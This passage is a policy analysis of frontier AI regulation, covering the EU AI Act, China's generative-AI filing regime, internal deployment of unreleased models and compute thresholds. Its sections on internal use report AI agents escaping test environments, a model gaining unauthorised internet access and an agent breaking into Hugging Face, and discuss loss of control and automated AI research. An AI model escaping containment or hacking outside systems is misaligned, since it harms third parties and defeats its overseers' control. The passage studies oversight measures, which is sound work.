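The EU considered wide coverage before it settled on light duties for all providers and risk assessment for a few. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces the changes. A 2021 draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, excluded general-purpose AI. A June 2022 draft extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to providers of general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. The Council adopted a version of this in December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched, and left the details to later legislation.

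According to Kutterer, the Council's text let a provider avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its usage policy. Coverage therefore depended on the provider's stated intentions about how people would use the model, which are much easier to change than plans to release it. A company could add a sentence banning the screening of job applicants and go on selling the same model to the same customers. Under a pure intent-to-deploy rule, the company could avoid its duties only by not releasing the model.

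In a September 2022 joint statement, ten industry associations led by BSA, a business software trade association, opposed including general-purpose AI at all (BSA, 2022). They argued that the proposals would abandon risk-based regulation of AI, burden low-risk products with "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations", and seriously harm open-source development and the use of AI in Europe.

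These companies had an interest in avoiding regulation, but part of their complaint was sound. The duties for high-risk systems are designed for systems with a known purpose, such as grading exams, which the provider can test for. A general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, and its provider does not know which ones customers will choose. The objection is weaker against an assessment that covers only catastrophic risks, because a developer can test whether a model gives real help with biological weapons without knowing who its customers are.

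The argument for including these models was that the industry had changed. The Commission's original proposal only expected model suppliers to cooperate with the companies that built AI systems. Kutterer explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, such as image classifiers, whose buyers could obtain the information they needed. General-purpose models have many more uses, and their developers often deal directly with the public. When somebody uses a general chatbot for legal advice, there may be no intermediary company that chose that use and tested the model for it.

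In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position closer to covering every model that a developer intends to deploy or let others use. It would have required developers to design, test and analyse foundation models in line with set requirements. Under the political agreement of December 2023, only the cheaper duties still applied to such a wide range of models.

California's lawmakers also narrowed their bill's coverage by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, lists this exclusion among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

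### China's filing regime

China provides the best evidence of what happens when a government applies a rule of this kind to a whole industry. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in the AGORA archive of AI laws, have been in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services provided through an API. Companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt.

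A first draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version limited this to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could influence what many people think or do. The change may have made little difference in practice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based partly on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, reports that the authorities generally applied the requirement to all public-facing generative AI, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses.

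In the procedure that Bit Wise describes, a company usually begins with an older form of algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. For the main filing, it submits a report on its security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the regulator test accounts so that officials, or agencies working for them, can try the model before launch. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing, but the regulator has much of the power of a licensing authority because it can keep a service offline until it is satisfied.

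The latest official count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). It distinguishes services that have completed the full national filing from applications that call a filed model and need only a local registration. The earlier figures below come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

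| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color points out that these are not counts of models or companies, since one company may file several services. They are still far higher than the roughly 30 notable models that Epoch AI expects to pass 10^26 operations by 2027.

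Many of the products are modest. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the older and newer registers in April 2025 and found 3,739 generative tools from about 2,000 companies. They included tools that make product pictures for online shops, one that writes meeting minutes and ten related to pets. Another 971 had "large model" in their names, but Trivium's analyst guessed that most were lightly adapted copies of a few well-known models.

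A small provider's burden depends mainly on how it uses the model. If the startup in the second case called a filed model through an API, it would need only to register locally and display the model's name and filing number to users. If it trained the model further or ran its own copy, it would need the full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. The compliance adviser Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that the full filing takes three to six months and the registration two to three. It also describes a test of more than 2,000 questions covering 31 safety risks. Both companies are vendors with some reason to make the process sound difficult, so their figures are only a rough guide.

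Other evidence suggests, however, that the process is demanding. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on agencies that prepare companies for the test. To pass, a model must refuse at least 95% of the prompts designed to produce politically sensitive or subversive content. A startup with one assistant cannot spread the cost of such help over many products, as a large company can.

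China's rules have a different purpose from laws on catastrophic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the 2024 standard behind the assessments. The standard names more than 30 risks, including biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, and gives guidance on answering questions about China's political system. A government that wants to control content has a reason to cover a picture generator for online shops, which could produce a forbidden image, but a government concerned only with mass casualties would not. China's experience is therefore better evidence about the work that wide coverage creates than about any reduction in catastrophic risk.

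That work falls on the regulator too. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that officials were struggling to keep up with the filings and were considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. The total was then no more than 190 and has since grown more than sixfold.

Filing has also left many problems undiscovered. In 2026, Chinese police inspected registered models and services across the country. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms inspected* reports that over 60% of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and that some companies' practices differed significantly from their written policies. Most operators had concentrated on preventing inappropriate answers, which the filing tests mainly check for, and lacked verifiable controls over model outputs and data use.

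## Models that are used internally and never released

An intent-to-deploy rule covers many weak models but misses some of the strongest. A developer can have its most capable model write code and run experiments for its own staff, with no plan to release it. If intent to deploy were the only trigger, the developer would not have to assess that model, however long its staff used it.

Long internal use is already normal. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. An intent-to-deploy rule would have covered GPT-4 because OpenAI meant to release it, but a duty that applied only on release would have taken effect six months too late. A company can also profit from a model it never releases, by selling software the model writes or by using the model to build better ones for sale. An intent-to-deploy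 rule could even encourage companies to keep models in-house, because a company that doubted a model's safety could avoid the assessment by doing so.

### Harms that need no release

In the simplest case, someone steals a model's weights and can then run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, whether or not it was ever released. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act classes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours.

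The same bill lists loss of control as a critical safety incident. A model that works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, may do things its developer never authorised. Internal models can be especially well placed to do damage this way because they may have access that an ordinary customer could not give a chatbot. Pistillo points out that a model doing AI research may need access to large amounts of computing power, the company's code and information about its security and oversight systems.

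Staff can also misuse a model. A developer may keep a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, for instance to measure what the model can do. An employee with access could ask that version for help with a cyberattack, and safeguards built for the public product might not apply.

The fourth danger is automated AI research, in which models design, train or improve their successors. People call this recursive self-improvement when it happens with little human involvement. Pistillo summarises the fear that progress could accelerate sharply and leave people unable to understand, audit or control the results. Full automation was not feasible when Pistillo wrote. An assessment at release would examine the resulting successor, but by then the developer might have handed much of the work of checking it to other models.

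### What happened in 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

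In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems to slow down or stop. But an incident like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside the bill for three reasons. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, it applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during structured testing.

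*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that California's governor cited dozens of recent cases of models escaping test environments and exploiting weaknesses on outside platforms. These incidents are good evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but weaker evidence that a written assessment would have prevented the harm, since some of the developers were already testing for dangerous abilities at the time.

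### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

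The Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the Act covers it, but argues that it covers most internal use. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying the system for the provider's own use in the EU. It also applies to anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, so a developer's Paris office could be covered if it uses a coding agent built in California. The Act may also apply when staff in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad.

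These provisions concern AI systems, but the duty to assess systemic risk concerns general-purpose models. Article 2 applies the Act to a model only once its provider places it on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, to bring internal models under the Act. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A model that does useful work inside a company usually needs software that supplies tools and permissions, so most internal models would count as placed on the market. A model without such software would stay outside the Act until release.

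However, Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply to a provider's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A company that screens its own job applicants with its model would probably fail the second condition. A company that uses its model to research new training methods has a better case. The Commission could reply that such research is essential to the next product, but "essential" would then have to cover inventing a product as well as running one.

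Pistillo notes that a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. This limits the passage developers rely on, but it also weakens Pistillo's own argument, because the rule that treats a model inside an internal system as placed on the market also comes from a recital. One argument for Pistillo's reading doesn't depend on that recital. If the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would still govern internal systems built on narrow models, which are usually less capable and less dangerous.

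### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system if its provider "specifically" developed it for scientific research and development and put it into service for that "sole purpose". Pistillo reads "specifically" and "sole" strictly. On this reading, a general-purpose model used for both research and drafting contracts would not qualify, nor would one that its developer built for sale and later used in a laboratory.

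The preamble distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a test based on scale and purpose from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research develops a product or improves how a company makes it. By this test, training a small model to have a fault in order to study that fault would be scientific research, while work on using chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

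Pistillo acknowledges weaknesses in the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include applied and privately funded work. Purpose doesn't clearly separate scientific from commercial work either, because if a model discovers a new way for networks to learn, that scientific result may become the basis of a commercial model six months later.

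Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when internal use begins, even if public release is months away. It is unclear whether the exemption covers every earlier stage, from planning through pre-training to post-training.

| Activity | Pistillo's reading | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
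| Testing a new model before staff use it for other work | Outside, under Article 2(8) | Which activities count as testing or development |
| Training a small model to study a fault | Outside, under Article 2(6) | Whether the findings will go into a product |
| Giving a coding agent to staff in the EU | Inside | Whether this is a purely internal process |
| Using a frontier model to develop its successor | Inside, if in the EU or with results used there | Whether the research is scientific, and whether it is essential to a product |

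Article 2(8) looks like the developers' best defence in the planned investigations, at least for unreleased models that escaped during evaluation. The defence would be weaker if staff were already using the same model for ordinary work. It might also be weaker if the developer later released the model, because the duties for models with systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including development before release. If the developer never releases the model, those duties would not apply unless internal use counts as release.

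### Quarterly reports to US authorities

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing.

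New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar summaries from large developers, and current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit a summary confidentially at least every three months, unless a Commerce Department official agreed to another schedule. Developers would also have to state in each incident report whether the incident was connected with internal use.

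Authorities learn from quarterly summaries about models they would otherwise never hear of, but the summaries can arrive late. A model that staff used for six months before release would appear in about two summaries, and the first might come almost three months after the use began. None of the three texts requires a developer to wait for an official response before its staff start using a model. The developer's own framework is the main check at that point. Under the FRONTIER Act, the framework would have to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally.

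Other proposals focus on automated research. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), incidents include evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the implications could be serious. The group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, as DiMolfetta reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

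### Testing before internal use

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal aimed at frontier AI and the companies that develop it, would go further than reporting. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justifies the bill partly by pointing to the models that left test environments and hacked other companies.

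According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

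A test before internal deployment would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which began during an evaluation. A law to prevent such a breach would have to regulate how developers contain models during training and testing. The recommendations that California's governor released in November call for independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors.

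Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would give the government more limited power. It would let a federal judge halt a model at the Commerce Department's request, but would bar every other agency from suspending development, deployment or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### The cost of including internal use

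Assessment rules that cover internal use require more assessments for each model released. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model in a year, gives five of them to staff for everyday work and releases one of the five. At the same illustrative price of $1 million per assessment, a rule limited to releases costs the developer $1 million. A rule that also covers everyday staff use costs $5 million, and one that covers every version costs $20 million. The cost of a quarterly summary depends much less on the number of versions, because one document can cover all internal use during the quarter.

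Earlier assessments also cause delay. Developers change a model repeatedly during post-training, so a test result from one month may be a poor guide to the version staff use the next. If every new version had to wait for government evaluators, researchers would lose time even on harmless changes, including those meant to make the model safer.

The law therefore needs to state clearly when an assessment is due. It cannot require a full assessment before any internal use, because testing a model involves using it. A more practical point may be when a model moves from research to staff use, which is when OpenAI conducts a review. Similarly, under SB 53, large developers are to review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. That wording allows small experiments without a review, but a company could dispute when its use became extensive.

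Rules on internal use are harder to enforce than rules on releases, which anyone can see. An authority can learn that a company has started using a new model internally only from the company's reports, a whistleblower or someone with access to its systems. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would have that access, and the FRONTIER Act would give outside verifiers access to the records and systems of the very largest developers. Either arrangement would be far too expensive for thousands of small companies.

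A rule covering internal use of every general-purpose model would also apply to a university group that trains a small model and runs it only on its own computers. The group would lose the freedom to experiment that it has under an intent-to-deploy rule. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act avoid this by requiring the quarterly summaries only from large developers of frontier models.

Defining "large" by revenue is a problem, however, because a company that keeps its models to itself may sell very little. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a forum commentary on a federal proposal, cites Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, as a major developer that a revenue test could miss. The FRONTIER Act sets a fairly low revenue threshold for large developers, $50 million over three years, but also requires them to have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A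 company with no revenue would not count as a large developer, however much it spent. Anthropic's framework would instead cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so a company that sold nothing could still have duties.

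## Using training compute to leave out low-risk models

A rule covering every model meant for release brings in thousands of weak models, and extending it to internal use brings in more. Lawmakers in Europe and America have mostly dealt with this by setting a compute threshold, so that developers have to assess large-scale risks only for models whose training took more than a set number of operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that the rules have converged on similar duties but differ on how large a model must be before they apply. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and the US states' is 10^26.

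Anderljung and colleagues argued for such a threshold in 2023. They expected any workable definition to cover too many models, so they wanted the law to exempt, clearly and in advance, every model with no reasonable probability of having dangerous capabilities. They gave 10^26 operations as an example of where the exemption could end. At 2023 prices, a training run of that size cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone, so small companies and universities could be certain that the law would not apply to them.

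This argument is mainly about models below the line. A model above it may turn out to be harmless, but somebody has to check.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold that September, and New York and Illinois followed.

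### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They start from scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have measured between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable. Greater capability increases risk because criminals can do more with the model, and because ordinary users rely on it more, so its failures matter more.

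Training compute is easy to calculate, even before training, and outsiders can check it. A cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing how the model works. A developer that trains less to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model, so this form of evasion also reduces the danger.

Compute also roughly tracks a developer's ability to pay for an assessment. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, running at full speed for a year, and a company that can afford that can also afford some safety staff.

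Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they want regulators to use it only as a first filter. They think a developer whose model exceeds the threshold should have to tell the regulator about it and look for dangers, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could demand some precautions from the start, but the developer should be able to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

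A risk assessment is a suitable requirement for models above a compute threshold because it involves examining the model more closely. If the threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer pays for an assessment and loses some time, but can still release the model.

### Example models and the two lines

The usual formula for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, gives a rough idea of which models each threshold covers. The examples below assume 15 trillion tokens of training data and count only pre-training.

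| Parameters | Training operations | EU line (10^25) | US line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Below | Below |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| 1 trillion, with 50 billion in use on any one token | 4.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

With this much data, a model crosses the EU line at about 111 billion parameters and the US line at about 1.1 trillion. More data has the same effect as more parameters, so the 400-billion-parameter model would also cross the US line if its developer trained it on 42 trillion tokens.

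In the last example, each token passes through only a small part of the network, a design that many developers now use. The model has two and a half times as many parameters as the 400-billion-parameter model but takes an eighth of the training compute. A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a law covers it.

### How many models the lines cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year and divided it between large and small training runs in the proportions seen in earlier years. Their 90% ranges were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expected the number of models added to rise each year.

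Epoch AI made a similar projection in 2025, with about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026. The figures given earlier, roughly 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, are also Epoch AI's. Kumar and Manning's range for 2028 falls between those two figures.

Kumar and Manning forecast that the EU's threshold, though ten times lower than the American one, will cover only about twice as many models. At the illustrative price of $1 million per assessment, developers would spend $103 million to $306 million in total under the EU's threshold and $45 million to $148 million under the American one. Without a threshold, assessing 5,000 models would cost $5 billion. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore affects total cost much less than the choice of whether to have a threshold at all.

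These forecasts are hard to check against the actual number of models in late 2026. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, but developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders must infer it from chips, prices and test scores. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates for its models had typically been too high. Any count that relied on those estimates may include Claude models that never exceeded 10^25 operations.

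The same disclosure casts doubt on Kumar and Manning's assumption that developers would keep dividing their computing between large and small runs much as before. If a company instead uses new chips for experiments, serving customers or many medium-sized runs, fewer models will pass 10^26 than forecast, although the models may still improve quickly.

### Lines that move

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far could keep the number steady. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

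That would make a regulator's workload easier to plan, but developers would find the rule harder to apply. A company planning to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would be covered if the largest training run so far had used 4 × 10^26, and exempt if it had used 6 × 10^26. Since developers keep these figures secret, the company could not tell whether the rule covered it. An authority could solve this by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing a threshold each year, though it would need the power to demand them.

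Under a relative threshold, a model can also drop out of coverage without becoming any safer. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 20 months, after which a model as large as the former record-holder would no longer be covered.

Whether this matters depends on what other developers have released by then. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, another one adds little danger. But if all the earlier models are available only through APIs with filters and monitoring, the first open-weight model at that level could add a great deal of danger, and its developer would have no duty to assess it.

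Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time instead of raising it, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. A formula could lower it according to how new models score on standard tests, which they compare to the way US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. If reaching a given ability took a third as much compute as the year before, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

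The disagreement comes from the different purposes a threshold can serve. Lowering it as methods improve is meant to keep covering the same level of danger, even if hundreds of companies reach the threshold. If it rises with the largest run instead, officials can focus their limited attention on the leading developers. Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower the threshold, and evidence that the covered models are safe, or that the rule has begun to burden small developers, as a reason to raise it. They add that the right level depends on how well society can withstand attacks and accidents.

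"Effective compute" adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer's methods were three times as efficient as a reference method, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.5 × 10^26. Effective compute tracks capability better than the unadjusted number does, but it is much harder to measure, and a company would have to reveal or at least test its trade secrets to calculate it.

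### Hooker's critique and the SB 1047 veto

Sara Hooker, one of the 24 contributors to the 2023 white paper, became a leading critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger predecessors, and techniques applied after pre-training could greatly improve a model with little extra compute. Hooker thought that the fixed thresholds in American and European rules lacked a sound justification and would fail to reduce risk. Hooker recommended combining thresholds that change over time with other measures of risk.

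Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for and described the existing rules inaccurately. They argued that both the executive order and the EU Act use compute mostly to decide which models deserve a closer look, so the measure need not be precise.

A second-stage review can clear a harmless model that exceeds the compute threshold, but it can't catch a dangerous model below the threshold, because that model never reaches the review. A crude first filter is therefore acceptable only if it errs mostly by including too many models, which is a reason to set the threshold low.

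California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Newsom wrote that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would impose strict standards on even basic functions of a large model.

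The point about small specialised models is partly a reason to write separate rules for them. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models, such as ones designed to find toxic compounds, out of their proposal because they thought more targeted laws should cover them. The 2023 executive order set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Even if a compute threshold misses some risky small models, that is no reason to exempt the large models above it.

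SB 1047 also had some protection against going out of date. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency would have set new compute thresholds by regulation, and the original definition would have stayed in force until it did. The bill also covered some fine-tuned versions of large models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, the bill took a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency and did not prescribe what developers' safety plans should contain. Newsom's acceptance of the same threshold suggests that he vetoed SB 1047 at least as much for how much it required of developers as for how it selected models.

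In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged the gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Capable models below 10^26

Anthropic provided the best evidence on this gap on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that many took far fewer.

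Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote on the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models, and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the design of these rules, but the disclosure does not obviously serve that interest. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than most developers, so it expects a lower threshold to affect it more than them.

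An outside evaluation supports the claim about algorithms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that it was the company's use of AI in its own research. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on less clearly defined tasks may have been slower.

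The trend had already begun by December 2024, when Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* listed several cases of a company's mid-sized or small model matching or beating its larger predecessor. Google said Gemini 1.5 Pro performed roughly as well as the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed its previous top model, Claude 3 Opus, on several tests.

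### How models improve without larger training runs

Better pre-training algorithms, including improved data or a better network design, let a model learn more from each operation. The model may therefore become more capable without using more operations.

Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model attempts problems in fields such as programming or mathematics and training rewards successful attempts. Kaplan used test scores to show how much this training can add. Anthropic's index combines results from many tests into one number. The second column below shows pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts text, so lower is better.

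| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three OpenAI models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both o1 and o3. Scores also rise from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

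Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use this measure of prediction to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Unlike a count of operations, the measure would reflect improvements in pre-training methods. But a limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that results vary with how each company divides text into tokens and chooses its data, which makes comparisons between companies difficult. Another weakness of using the measure to decide which models are covered is that a developer learns the exact figure only by training the model.

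Distillation transfers abilities from a large model to a smaller one by training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. Companies have a strong reason to do this because large models are expensive to run. In late 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI.

Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of worked examples for the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing the examples takes 8 × 10^23 operations. Training the smaller model on them takes another 4.2 × 10^23. Together, these raise the smaller model's total from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 7.5 × 10^24, which is still under the EU's threshold, although the model it learned from is well above that threshold.

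Developers can also let a model compute for longer when it answers. The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. This computation happens after training, so a threshold on training compute does not count it, even if it makes the model much more capable.

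Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, a model pre-trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one pre-trained with 2 × 10^26.

### What each law counts

Kaplan's disclosure does not show that any particular Claude model is outside SB 53. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the law counts computing used for fine-tuning and later modifications as well as pre-training, and the statute also names reinforcement learning. Kaplan did not give a figure for each model, and Anthropic's total may not include everything that California counts. A model just under 10^26 by Anthropic's method could therefore be over it by California's.

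The EU's count is broader in one respect. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes the computing used for any work meant to make the model more capable before its release. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and using a model to write training data. The 8 × 10^23 operations in the distillation example would so count towards the 10^25 threshold. The passage does not clearly include the much larger amount used to train the model that generated the examples.

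| Computing used for | EU, 10^25 | California, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts if meant to improve the model before release | Counts |
| Writing synthetic training data | Counts | Not named |
| Training a larger model that writes the data | Unclear | Not named |
| Answering users | Does not count | Does not count |

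Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute because they thought fine-tuning used too little to matter. They also argued that the scaling laws describe only pre-training and that developers adjust a model too often to keep recalculating the total. But if post-training used about 59% as much compute as pre-training, the 70-billion-parameter model would exceed the EU's threshold, and a count of pre-training alone would still exempt it.

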